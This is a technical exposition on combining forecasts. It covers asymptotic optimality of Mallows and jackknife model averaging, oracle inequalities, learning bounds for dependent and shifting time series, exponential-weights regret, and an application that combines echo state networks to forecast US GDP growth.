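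The network had lower errors than the best published results on several benchmark datasets of real data. Montero-Manso and Scharth also compared it with an equal-weight average of two networks, each trained on one of the two families.

| Dataset | Share of series on which the learned combination beat equal weights |
|---|---|
| M4 yearly | 50.7% |
| M4 quarterly | 50.3% |
| Tourism yearly | 59.1% |
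| Tourism quarterly | 52.9% |
| M1 yearly | 48.2% |
| M1 quarterly | 54.9% |

Except on the yearly tourism data, the two methods were close to even, and on the yearly M1 data the learned combination won on slightly less than half of the series. These shares do not measure the size of the wins and losses, and the simulated mixtures may not closely resemble the real series. Extensive training also cannot add observations to a particular series, which may contain little information about its own best weight. Even so, the network gained little despite avoiding much of the instability of weights fitted to one short series. This supports Elliott and Liao's view that equal weights are usually close to the best weights when the candidates are of similar quality.

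## What large-sample guarantees for combined forecasts leave open

In small samples, equal weights often forecast as well as estimated ones. Econometricians have proved that some methods of estimating convex weights are asymptotically optimal, meaning that with enough data the estimated weights forecast as well as the best possible ones. These proofs don't contradict the small-sample results, because they describe what happens as the sample grows without limit.

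The theorems concern candidates that the forecaster fits on the same $n$ observations as the weights. Write each outcome as $y_i=\mu_i+e_i$, where $\mu_i$ is its mean given the inputs and $e_i$ is noise with variance $\sigma^2$. The loss of a combination is the total squared distance between its fitted values and the means,

$$L(w)=\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\mu_i-\sum_jw_j\hat f_j(x_i)\Big)^2 .$$

A method that chooses the weights $\hat w$ is asymptotically optimal if, as $n$ grows,

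$$\frac{L(\hat w)}{\min_w L(w)}\to1\quad\text{in probability.}$$

This loss leaves out the noise, which makes the guarantee more demanding. Suppose the noise variance is 1, and the average squared distance from the means is 0.01 for the best weights and 0.02 for the estimated ones. The expected squared errors on new outcomes are then 1.01 and 1.02, which are almost equal, but the ratio of the losses is 2.

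### How the Mallows criterion works

Nobody can minimise $L(w)$ directly, because the means are unknown. Hansen (2007), in *Least Squares Model Averaging*, introduced Mallows averaging, which minimises a criterion $C(w)$ instead. As before, the criterion is the total training error plus $2\sigma^2$ times the weighted number of parameters. For fixed weights, this penalty exactly offsets the amount by which the training error is too low on average, so

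$$\mathbb E\,C(w)=\mathbb E\,L(w)+n\sigma^2 .$$

The last term is the same for all weights. In the earlier combination of three regressions, the weighted number of parameters was 4.7. With 50 observations, a noise variance of 1 and an expected loss of 6, the training error averages 46.6 and the criterion averages 56, which is 50 more than the expected loss.

The equation holds for weights fixed in advance, but the forecaster picks the weights for which the criterion happens to be low. Optimality therefore requires the chance errors in the criterion to be small relative to the loss for all weights at once. With normal noise, the part of the error that varies with the weights has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{8\sigma^2\,\mathbb E L(w)}$. This bound is 2.8 per cent of an expected loss of $10{,}000\sigma^2$ and 28 per cent of a loss of $100\sigma^2$, but it is larger than a loss of $5\sigma^2$.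 This explains the theorem's central condition that the total expected loss of even the best weights must grow without limit.

### The theorems and their conditions

Hansen proved optimality for nested regressions whose noise has the same variance at every observation. The proof also restricts the weights to a grid, and a finer grid requires noise with thinner tails. Weights in steps of 0.1, for example, require the noise to have a bounded 44th moment, which normal noise has.

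*Least squares model averaging by Mallows criterion* (Wan, Zhang and Zou, 2010) extended the result to all convex weights and to non-nested regressions. According to *Jackknife model averaging* (Hansen and Racine, 2012), the 2010 proof greatly limits the number of candidate models.

Hansen and Racine wanted a method that also works when the noise variance differs between observations. They predict each outcome from models fitted without it, written $\hat f_{j,-i}$, and choose the convex weights that minimise

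$$\mathrm{CV}(w)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big(y_i-\sum_jw_j\hat f_{j,-i}(x_i)\Big)^2 .$$

This jackknife criterion needs neither a penalty nor an estimate of $\sigma^2$, because an outcome's own noise cannot affect its prediction. With least squares, the forecaster can compute the leave-one-out residuals without refitting by dividing each ordinary residual by one minus the observation's leverage, which is the weight of its own outcome in its fitted value. For example, a residual of 2 with a leverage of 0.2 becomes 2.5.

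For regressions, their theorem allows any number of candidates but limits how many can have the same number of parameters. It still restricts the weights to a grid, though they ignore this restriction in practice. *A New Study on Asymptotic Optimality of Least Squares Model Averaging* (Zhang, 2020) uses a more general set of weights, allows more regressors and replaces some obscure conditions with ones that are easier to interpret.

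These are theorems about regression, and their assumptions fit forecasting imperfectly. Hansen and Racine's result covers only random samples. *Least Squares Forecast Averaging* (Hansen, 2008) applies Mallows weights to forecasts but proves they are optimal only when the data have no dependence over time.

### Convergence with no stated sample size

None of these theorems gives a sufficient sample size. Hansen and Racine illustrate the problem with wage data on 526 people. On each of 1,000 random splits, they fitted 11 regressions with between 2 and 64 parameters to part of the data and combined them to predict the rest. The table gives median squared prediction errors relative to jackknife averaging.

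| Observations used for fitting | Mallows averaging | One model, selected by BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.46 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 1.11 | 1.01 |
| 300 | 1.04 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

With 500 observations, Mallows and jackknife averaging were almost equally accurate, but with 100 the Mallows error was more than four times the jackknife error. Hansen and Racine suspect that the cause is the estimate of the noise variance, which comes from a large regression. With a different set of 30 candidate models, Mallows averaging was within 1 per cent of the jackknife at every sample size, so the sample size it needs to match the jackknife depends on the candidates. Selecting one model was also about as accurate as jackknife averaging in every row of the table.

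An asymptotically optimal method can do worse than a simpler one in small samples. In Hansen's simulations, Mallows averaging usually had the lowest risk and often beat the best single regression. But with 50 observations and coefficients that shrank quickly, weights based on BIC had much lower risk. As the sample grew, the relative performance of the BIC weights worsened and that of Mallows averaging improved.

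### A benchmark that depends on the candidates

Asymptotic optimality compares a method only with other weightings of the same candidates, and poor candidates can make the guarantee easier to satisfy. Suppose every candidate is always at least 10 units too high. The best weights then have an average squared loss of at least 100. If estimating the weights adds $2/n$ to that loss, the method's loss is within 0.02 per cent of the best at $n=100$, although its forecasts are still at least 10 units too high. Hansen and Racine acknowledge that optimality is conditional on the given candidates, and their theorem doesn't require the best average loss to approach zero.

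The order in which a forecaster adds variables to nested regressions changes the benchmark. Suppose the smallest regression has only a constant, the next adds a useless variable, and the largest also adds a useful one. Every regression that contains the useful variable also contains the useless one, so a convex combination cannot keep a larger share of the useful variable's estimated effect than of the useless one's.

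If the variables are uncorrelated, the noise variance is 1, and the useful variable contributes 9 to the sum of squared means, the best convex weights have an expected loss of 2.64. Adding the useful variable first would reduce this to 1.90. A method can be close to optimal for either order, so the forecaster can't use the guarantee to identify the worse one.

Hansen and Racine argue that negative weights would not improve combinations of linear regressions. This example is an exception, because weights of 1, −0.9 and 0.9 remove the useless variable and give 1.90 even in the worse order. The guarantee uses convex weights as its benchmark, so it does not show that they are the best choice.

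### When one candidate is correct

The guarantee can fail when the candidates include a correct model of fixed size. The total expected loss of such a model is $\sigma^2$ times its number of parameters, which does not grow with the sample, so the central condition fails. To show why this matters, the table gives the loss added by estimating the weights as a share of the loss at the best weights, assuming that estimation adds $2/n$ to the average loss per observation.

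| Average loss at the best weights | n = 100 | n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5/\sqrt n$, every candidate is an approximation | 40% | 4% |
| $5/n$, a five-parameter candidate is correct | 40% | 40% |

At 100 observations the two cases look identical. With more data, a forecaster whose candidates are all approximations can reduce the error by giving more weight to larger models, but this error falls more slowly than $1/n$, so the error added by estimating the weights becomes small relative to it. In the second row, both errors fall at the same rate.

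Mallows averaging has this problem even with two regressions. Suppose the correct regression contains only a constant and the other adds a useless variable. In 32 per cent of samples, however long the record, the variable appears helpful enough by chance that the larger regression receives some weight. With normal noise of known variance, the expected loss is 33 per cent above that of the correct model at every sample size.

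*Cross-validation for selecting the penalty factor in least squares model averaging* (2022) deals with this by changing the penalty. It explains that the factor of 2 in the criterion is usually preferable when every candidate is an approximation, while $\log n$ is optimal when one candidate is correct. In the two-regression example, $\log n$ reduces the excess to 11 per cent at 100 observations and 2 per cent at 10,000. A forecaster does not know which case applies, so the paper uses cross-validation to choose the factor.

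The failure is less serious than it looks from the ratio. In both rows of the table, estimating the weights adds only 0.0002 to the average loss at $n=10{,}000$. If the noise variance is 1, no forecaster would notice a difference that small. *Optimal Model Averaging Based on Generalized Method of Moments* (Zhang, 2021) finds a similar division for another class of estimators. Its averaging method is optimal when all candidates are wrong, and still converges at the usual rate of $1/\sqrt n$ when at least one is right.

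### Convergence for one truth at a time

A method can converge to the best choice for every fixed truth and still do badly for some truth at every sample size. In the earlier bread shop example, 10,000 days of data are enough to identify the better model if the probability of selling 14 loaves is 0.55, but not if it is 0.505. Convergence is uniform only if a single sample size is enough for all truths.

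The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster uses BIC to decide whether to add one variable to a regression, where the variable and the normal noise each have variance 1. For any fixed coefficient, the probability that BIC makes the right choice tends to one as the sample grows. The table instead uses the coefficient at which BIC includes the variable half the time, and gives the total expected loss from estimating the variable's effect.

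| Observations | Coefficient | Always include | Select by BIC | Mallows averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.215 | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.030 | 1.0 | 5.1 | 1.4 |

BIC selection does worse with more data because its threshold rises with $\log n$, so it omits variables with larger total effects. Mallows averaging avoids this because its penalty per parameter stays fixed and it can keep part of the estimated effect. Raising the Mallows penalty to $\log n$ would help when the small model is exactly correct, but the loss for the least favourable coefficient would grow without limit, as it does with BIC.

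Non-uniform convergence also makes it hard to say how accurate the estimates are. Hansen reports that Leeb and Pötscher argued that the distribution of estimates made after model selection cannot be estimated uniformly. However large the sample, the forecaster's measure of uncertainty would be misleading under some data-generating processes.

*Distribution Theory of the Least Squares Averaging Estimator* (Liu, 2013) shows that estimates combined with fixed weights are approximately normal in large samples. When the weights are estimated from the data, the distribution is non-standard and cannot be approximated by simulation, so ordinary confidence intervals around the averaged estimate can be wrong.

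Uniform results are possible for some narrower questions. Canen and Song construct a confidence set for the best convex weights that remains valid even when some of those weights are zero. They test whether each possible weighting could be the best, given the data, and keep those that pass. The set doesn't guarantee that the estimated weights forecast well.

### What should grow

A large-sample guarantee also requires an assumption about what happens to the set of candidate models as the sample grows. Hansen's theorem allows the number of models to stay fixed or grow. In the simulations, it grew in proportion to the cube root of the sample size, from 11 with 50 observations to 30 with 1,000.

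A forecaster with ten candidates and 100 observations could be at the start of many different sequences. In this case, the optimal rate for convex weights on fixed candidates is 0.10, ignoring constants.

| How the number of candidates grows | Candidates at n = 10,000 | Rate for convex weights |
|---|---|---|
| It stays fixed | 10 | 0.001 |
| In proportion to √n | 100 | 0.010 |
| In proportion to n | 1,000 | 0.018 |

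The extra error from learning the weights falls in every row, but by a factor of 100 in the first and less than 6 in the last. With unrestricted weights, it would not fall at all in the last row. The forecaster has the same data whichever sequence a theorem assumes, and so cannot use the data to choose between these limits.

### Why different weightings are hard to tell apart

Forecasters usually fit each candidate model first and the weights afterwards. In *The Impact of Sampling Variability on Estimated Combinations of Distributional Forecasts*, Zischke, Martin and colleagues (2022) proved that in large samples, the sample-to-sample variation in the combination's accuracy comes almost entirely from fitting the candidates.

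Near the best weights, the expected loss is flat, so a small error in the weights has an effect proportional to its square. The loss is usually not flat in the candidates' parameters, because the values that suit each candidate alone differ slightly from those that suit the combination. A small error in these parameters therefore has an effect proportional to the error. If both errors are about $1/\sqrt n$, the effects at 100 observations are roughly 0.01 for the weights and 0.1 for the parameters. At 10,000 observations they are 0.0001 and 0.01.

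Fitting the parameters and weights together makes the loss flat in all directions. Zischke and colleagues prove that, in the limit, joint fitting gives more accurate forecasts and less variation, and they found it more accurate on daily returns of the S&P 500. But it is often too difficult when there are many parameters. Their theorems concern probability forecasts, although they expect the same results for point forecasts.

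The flatness of the loss also weakens tests that compare two weightings of the same candidates. Frazier and colleagues show that, when the forecaster fits the weights in a separate step, the usual test reliably detects a difference only if the weights differ by more than about $n^{-1/4}$. This is because a difference in weights changes the expected loss by about the square of that difference, and the test can detect only changes in loss of about $1/\sqrt n$ or more. Ignoring constants, the threshold is 0.32 with 100 observations and 0.18 with 1,000.

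In one simulation, the best weights were 0.25 and 0.75. Half of each sample was used to fit the combination and the other half to compare it with equal weights. At every sample size below 1,000 observations, the test detected the disadvantage of equal weights less than half the time. When the fixed weights were the best, a test designed to reject 5 per cent of the time almost never did. Finding no significant difference is therefore weak evidence that two weightings are equally good.

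These results describe how much a combination's accuracy varies, which is a different quantity from its average loss. They can therefore be consistent with the view that equal weights win because estimated weights are noisy, even though they seem to contradict it. Zischke and colleagues contrast their result with the analysis by Claeskens and colleagues, in which estimating the weights adds bias and variance. Errors in the candidates' parameters can make the combination better or worse than expected, and to first order these effects cancel over many samples. Errors in the weights are smaller, but their effects do not cancel because they always move the combination away from its best weights.

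The large-sample result also keeps the number of candidates fixed. With two candidates and 10,000 observations, $M/n$ is 0.0002, far below the 0.01 of $1/\sqrt n$. With ten candidates and 100 observations, both are 0.1, so a forecaster with a short record cannot treat the error from estimating the weights as negligible.

### What oracle inequalities add

An oracle inequality bounds the excess loss at every sample size instead of describing its limit. Peng notes that earlier asymptotic results for Mallows averaging do not show how fast the excess shrinks or whether their restrictions on the candidates are necessary. A finite-sample bound of order $M/n$ shows the rate and also covers the case where one candidate is correct, because the excess still shrinks even if its ratio to the best loss does not.

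For a fixed number of candidates $M$, bounding the excess average loss by a constant multiple of $M/n$ implies asymptotic optimality whenever the total loss at the best weights grows without limit, because the best average loss is then eventually much larger than the excess. Asymptotic optimality does not imply such a bound, because the ratio of the combination's loss to the best loss can tend to one arbitrarily slowly.

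But we can't work out a sufficient sample size from an oracle inequality with an unknown constant either. With ten candidates, 100 observations and a noise variance of 1, a constant of 1 would limit the excess to 0.1, while a constant of 20 would allow an excess of 2, twice the noise variance. Peng's theorems don't give a numerical value for the constant. Some bounds do, including the one by Juditsky and colleagues for matching the best single candidate, but they use a less demanding benchmark.

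Oracle inequalities of this kind also have to hold for the least favourable data-generating process, so their bounds can be far larger than the actual error on ordinary data. They share the weakness of comparing a method only with combinations of the given candidates.

Equal weights satisfy neither kind of guarantee unless they are close to the best weights, because their excess loss does not shrink as data accumulate. But in the earlier example of two forecasters with noise variances of 1 and 1.5, equal weights do better on average than estimated weights until there are 64 observations.

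## Forecasting with dependent and changing data

Most of the guarantees so far assume independent observations from a fixed distribution, but forecasters usually work with time series. The hull theorem and Jensen's inequality still hold, because neither depends on how the data are generated. However, the step from complexity to the generalisation gap fails, because its proof swaps single observations at random, which requires them to be independent.

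Suppose the bread shop sells 10 or 14 loaves equally often in the long run, but each day's sales repeat the previous day's with a fixed probability. One model always forecasts 10 and the other always forecasts 14, so a convex combination fitted to 100 days forecasts the average sales over those days. Risk here means the expected loss on a day in the distant future.

| Probability of repeating | Independent days that give an equally precise average | Average gap |
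|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (independent) | 100 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 12 | 0.69 |
| 0.99 | 1.8 | 4.52 |

The Rademacher bound on the average gap is 2.55 in every row because the two forecasts never change. The gap exceeds the bound in the last row.

### Mixing and the blocking argument

A series is mixing if the dependence between its past and its future tends to zero as the gap between them grows. The coefficient $\beta(k)$ measures how much knowing the series up to today can change the probability of an event $k$ or more steps ahead, averaged over possible pasts. For the shop with a repeat probability of 0.9, $\beta(1)$ is 0.40 and $\beta(12)$ is 0.03.

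Mohri and Rostamizadeh gave the first Rademacher bounds for such data in 2008, in *Rademacher Complexity Bounds for Non-I.I.D. Processes*. The bounds apply to stationary series, whose behaviour does not depend on the date. With 240 monthly observations, the method could form 20 blocks of 12 months and put alternate blocks into two groups of ten. The blocks in each group are then a year apart and nearly independent. The proof swaps whole blocks instead of single months, which preserves the dependence within each block.

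For two groups of $\mu$ blocks of length $a$, and losses between 0 and $c$, the result is that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$R(f)\le\hat R(f)+2\,\mathfrak R_\mu(\ell\circ\mathcal F)+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta')}{2\mu}},\qquad \delta'=\delta-2(\mu-1)\beta(a).$$

The bound uses the complexity for $\mu$ independent observations, so 240 months count as only ten. Suppose a two-valued monthly series repeats its last value with probability 0.75. For ten candidates, absolute error, and predictions and outcomes between −1 and 1, the bound on the gap at 95 per cent confidence is 2.2, which is useless because absolute error cannot exceed 2 here. For 240 independent months, the bound would be 0.43. With a repeat probability of 0.9, blocks of 12 months give no bound at this confidence level because $\delta'$ is negative.

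The figure of ten understates the information in the data. In the series with a repeat probability of 0.75, the average of 240 months is as precise as the average of about 80 independent months. *Learning from weakly dependent data under Dobrushin's condition* (2019) describes the blocking step as thinning the sample, and gets much better bounds when the observations have a limited total influence on one another. However, it covers predicting an outcome from inputs, not a series from its own past.

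Blocking equally weakens the guarantees for selecting a model and for fitting convex weights, since both now depend on $\mathfrak R_\mu$ and the hull theorem still applies. A more serious problem is that the series may not be mixing or stationary. Mohri and Kuznetsov, in *Time Series Prediction*, point out that trends and periodic signals violate these assumptions, and that a forecaster cannot test whether they hold.

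### Sequential Rademacher complexity

Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, work with a version of the complexity that needs neither assumption. In the ordinary version, the sample is fixed before anyone tosses the coins. In the sequential version, each observation can depend on the earlier tosses, much as tomorrow's demand can depend on today's. The possible observations form a tree $\mathbf z$, in which each toss decides which of two branches to follow. The sequential complexity uses the tree on which the class matches the signs best:

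$$\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{seq}}_n(\mathcal G)=\sup_{\mathbf z}\,\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\sigma_t\,g\big(z_t(\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_{t-1})\big)\Big].$$

Taking convex combinations does not change this complexity either. Fixing the tree and the signs determines the $n$ observations along the path, so the proof of the hull theorem still applies to them.

For some classes, the sequential complexity is much larger than the ordinary one. The step functions, which jump from 0 to 1 at a threshold, are an example. Suppose the first observation is 0.5 and each later one halves the range in which the threshold could still lie. After the signs +, −, + the observations are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.375, and a threshold of 0.3 gives 1 at each plus and 0 at the minus. For every sequence of signs, some step function gives 1 at each plus and 0 at each minus, so the sequential complexity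 is 0.5 however long the series. The ordinary complexity at 100 observations is 0.075. The staircases that make up the hull have the same two complexities.

For a list of $M$ candidates whose predictions lie between −1 and 1, the sequential complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\ln M/n}$, the same bound as for independent data. This helps when combining forecasts, because the candidates usually form a short list.

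The complexity bounds a different gap, however. Write $\ell_t(f)$ for the loss of $f$ on date $t$. For any distribution over sequences, whatever the dependence,

$$\mathbb E\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{t=1}^n\Big(\mathbb E[\ell_t(f)\mid\text{past}]-\ell_t(f)\Big)\le2\,\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{seq}}_n(\ell\circ\mathcal F).$$

The left side compares the losses that occurred with those expected on each date, given everything before it. With ten candidates, 100 observations, squared error, and predictions and outcomes between −1 and 1, the right side is at most 0.86 for the candidates and 1.13 for their hull, the same as for independent data. The hull figure again treats the squared loss as a convex combination of products of errors. Contraction, the more general method, gives a much looser bound here, because its sequential version multiplies the complexity by about 1,500 at this sample size.

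*Rademacher Complexity of Stationary Sequences* applies the same approach to stationary series and derives risk bounds similar to those for independent data. Without stationarity, the inequality covers only past dates and not the next one, which the forecaster needs to predict.

### Discrepancy between the past and the next date

Kuznetsov and Mohri (2018), in *Theory and Algorithms for Forecasting Time Series*, add a term for the difference. They let the forecaster give each past date a weight $q_t$. These are weights on observations, not on models, and usually sum to one. The discrepancy is

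$$\mathrm{disc}(q)=\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\Big(\mathbb E[\ell_{n+1}(f)\mid\text{past}]-\sum_{t=1}^nq_t\,\mathbb E[\ell_t(f)\mid\text{past at }t]\Big).$$

Their bound on the expected loss at the next date is the sum of the weighted training error, the discrepancy, and terms for complexity and chance. The complexity and chance terms shrink as the forecaster spreads the weight over more dates. The discrepancy is zero for independent observations from one distribution, but in general it need not shrink as the record grows.

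Suppose the shop sells 10 or 14 loaves a day for 80 days, and then 18 or 22 for the next 20 days and afterwards. The models still forecast 10 and 14. If all 100 days count equally, the expected loss on the next day exceeds the average expected loss in the record by 76.8 for the lower forecast and 25.6 for the higher one. The gap for every convex combination lies between these two values, so no choice of weights removes it. Using only the last 20 days reduces the discrepancy to zero but leaves only a fifth of the data. Even then, the best forecast in the hull is 14, while average sales are 20.

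Combining forecasts can also create a discrepancy when the individual candidates have none. Suppose two forecasts always have errors with variance 1, but in a crisis the correlation between the errors rises from 0 to 0.8. The risk of each forecast stays the same, but the risk of their equal-weighted average rises from 0.5 to 0.9. A forecaster with only pre-crisis data would expect averaging to reduce risk by half, when in the crisis it reduces risk by only a tenth. The equality of Rademacher complexities does not rule this out.

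Convex weights can help, though, compared with less restricted weights. In one of Kuznetsov and Mohri's examples, a series moves down by one with probability $p$ and up by one otherwise. One candidate forecasts a fall and the other a rise. If the weights sum to one, the error of the combination does not depend on the level of the series, and the discrepancy is zero even if the series is not stationary. If the weights sum to 1.1, the error includes a tenth of the current level, which is the leftover multiple of the outcome described earlier. Past losses at a level of 10 are then a poor guide to losses at 100.

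In another version of the example, the probability of a fall depends on the current level. Weighting all dates equally then generally leaves a discrepancy, but the forecaster can remove it by using only the dates when the series was at its current level.

Kuznetsov and Mohri show that a forecaster can estimate part of the discrepancy by comparing weighted past losses with the losses on the most recent dates. The rest is the change between those recent dates and the next one, which the forecaster has to assume is small. Kuznetsov and Mohri also extend the stability bound for a fitted predictor to such series, but this bound includes the discrepancy too, so a stable procedure has no more protection from change than a simple class.

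### Structural breaks

A structural break is a sudden change in the process that generates the data. Hendry and Clements (2004) argue in *Pooling of forecasts* that combining forecasts is likely to help when the process is subject to location shifts, which are breaks in its average level. They also argue that simple averages may then do better than estimated weights.

Suppose the observations in a series are independent, with mean 100 and variance 1. Model A always forecasts 100, and model B forecasts the latest observation. The mean of the series later rises to 104 and stays there. The table gives expected squared errors.

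| Forecast | Before the break | On the date of the break | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1.00 | 17.00 | 17.00 |
| Model B | 2.00 | 18.00 | 2.00 |
| Equal weights | 1.25 | 17.25 | 5.25 |

Before the break, the best weights put everything on A, even if negative weights are allowed. A forecaster who learned those weights perfectly and kept them would have an error of 17 after the break, compared with 5.25 for equal weights. More data from before the break would only make the forecaster more confident in the wrong weights. Equal weights protect against the break, but their error is 0.25 higher than that of the best weights for as long as nothing changes.

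B contributes nothing before the break and is the better model after it. Hendry and Clements conclude from such cases that averaging all the contending models, including those that currently look redundant, can be sensible. They also point out that when a break occurs unexpectedly during the forecast period, as in the middle column, most forecasts err in the same direction, and combining them is unlikely to improve much on the best one.

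Correcting forecasts for their recent errors worked well in a later analysis of the airline data that Bates and Granger used in 1969. This suggests that their original combination succeeded because of location shifts. If so, part of the historical evidence for combining forecasts has little to do with overfitting.

### Prediction with expert advice

A forecaster who makes no assumption about how the data arise can still have a guarantee, provided it concerns performance relative to the candidates. In prediction with expert advice, the forecaster combines $M$ forecasts on each date, sees the outcome, and then updates the weights. The exponential-weights method, also known as Hedge, starts from equal weights and uses

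$$w_{t+1,j}=\frac{w_{t,j}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,j}}}{\sum_kw_{t,k}\,e^{-\eta\,\ell_{t,k}}},$$

where $\ell_{t,j}$ is the loss of model $j$ in round $t$ and $\eta$ is the learning rate. Mirror averaging, which matches the best candidate at the fast rate, averages weights of this kind over the rounds.

The forecaster's regret is the total loss over $n$ rounds minus that of the best single model in hindsight. To bound it, let $L_j$ be the total loss of model $j$ and consider the sum $\sum_je^{-\eta L_j}$. It starts at $M$ and ends no lower than $e^{-\eta L^*}$, where $L^*$ is the best model's total. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's lemma shows that each round multiplies the sum by at most $e^{-\eta\bar\ell_t+\eta^2/8}$, where $\bar\ell_t$ is the weighted average of the models' losses. Writing $\bar L$ for the total of these averages and taking logarithms gives

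$$\bar L-L^*\le\frac{\ln M}{\eta}+\frac{\eta n}{8},$$

which is $\sqrt{n\ln M/2}$ at the best learning rate. For a convex loss, the combined forecast does at least as well as $\bar L$, by Jensen's inequality.

With ten models and 100 rounds, the learning rate is 0.43, and a model's weight relative to another's falls by about a third in a round where its loss is 1 higher. The forecaster's average loss per round exceeds the best model's by at most 0.11, or at most 0.19 with 1,000 models. Every step of the proof is an inequality about numbers between 0 and 1, so the bound holds for data with trends or breaks, and even when an opponent chooses the outcomes to make the forecaster fail.

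Regret measures loss relative to the best single model, so it can be low even when the forecasts are poor. Suppose one model always forecasts 0, another always forecasts 1, and the outcome is 0 for 50 days and then 1 for 50 days. Under absolute error, each model has an average loss of 0.5. Exponential weights have an average loss of 0.505, so their average regret is only 0.005, although equal weights would have done slightly better, at 0.5. Exponential weighting shifts weight towards the first model in the first half of the record and back towards the second model in the second half. A forecaster who switched models at the right time would have had no loss.

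A forecaster can aim to match the best fixed convex weighting, a somewhat better benchmark than the best single model. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that, for a convex loss with slope at most $L$, some method has an average regret of at most $2L\,\mathfrak R^{\mathrm{seq}}_n(\mathcal F)$ relative to the best member of the class. The same bound holds relative to the best fixed convex weighting, because the hull has the same sequential complexity as the candidates. For absolute error, ten candidates and 100 rounds, the bound is 0.43 when errors can be as large as 2. The proof does not construct the method. The bound also does not help the forecaster in the example above, where every fixed convex weighting has an average loss of 0.5.

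Regret measures performance on the forecasts already made, but not the error of the next one. *Time series prediction and online learning* (2016) connects the two by giving generalisation guarantees for predictors derived from regret-minimising methods. It uses these guarantees to design combinations for series that are neither stationary nor mixing.

### Combining 1,000 networks to forecast GDP

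*From Many Models, One* studies these methods theoretically and applies them to US output growth. The candidates are echo state networks, a type of reservoir model in which the internal connections are drawn at random and then fixed. The forecaster fits only a final linear layer. Different random draws give networks of very different accuracy, so the forecaster has many candidates and no obvious way to choose between them in advance.

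Besides exponential weights, the paper considers Follow-the-Leader, which puts all the weight on the model with the lowest total loss so far. This is empirical risk minimisation over single candidates, repeated every quarter. The theory assumes losses between 0 and 1 and a gap $\Delta$ between the expected losses of the best model and the runner-up. With losses that are independent over time, the expected total regret of Follow-the-Leader is at most

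$$2+\frac{2\ln M+4}{\Delta^2}$$

for any number of rounds. There is a similar bound for exponential weights with a decreasing learning rate, and both extend to losses whose dependence fades quickly enough.

These bounds do not grow with the length of the record, so the average regret falls like $1/n$, but the constants are large. With ten models and a gap of 0.1, the bound is about 860 for Follow-the-Leader and 365 for decreasing exponential weights, while total regret over 100 rounds cannot exceed 100. For dependent losses, the main bound for Follow-the-Leader is above 5,000, however weak the dependence. A pool of 1,000 similar networks probably has a much smaller gap, which makes the bounds even larger. In simulations, the bounds were conservative, and actual regret hardly varied with the degree of dependence.

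The empirical test covers 48 quarters and uses 33 monthly and daily predictors and pools of 1,000 networks. The table gives squared errors relative to those of the historical-average forecast. AdaHedge is a version of exponential weights that tunes its own learning rate.

| Pool | Single network | Simple average | Follow-the-Leader | AdaHedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design B, random draws only | 0.682 | 0.730 | 0.587 | 0.590 |
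| Design B, memory and penalty also varied | 0.682 | 0.832 | 0.465 | 0.484 |
| Design A, penalty also varied | 0.901 | 0.741 | 0.907 | 0.588 |

A standard autoregression had an error of 0.758. The lowest error, 0.465, was 44 per cent below that of the simple average of the same networks. AdaHedge beat the simple average in all 16 pools compared, and Follow-the-Leader beat it in 14. The forecast combination puzzle does not appear here, perhaps because the pools contain so many poor models. When the penalty varied, about a fifth of the networks had a penalty so strong that their forecasts were close to zero, and including them makes a simple average less accurate.

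The results are better evidence for adapting to past performance than for averaging. Follow-the-Leader, which normally uses one network at a time, produced the lowest error in the study, 0.465. It was also the less reliable of the two methods. In the last row, spreading the weight reduced the error from 0.907 to 0.588. The 0.465 is also the best result from more than 100 combinations of method and pool, all judged on the same 48 quarters, so a forecaster who had to choose both beforehand should expect a smaller gain.
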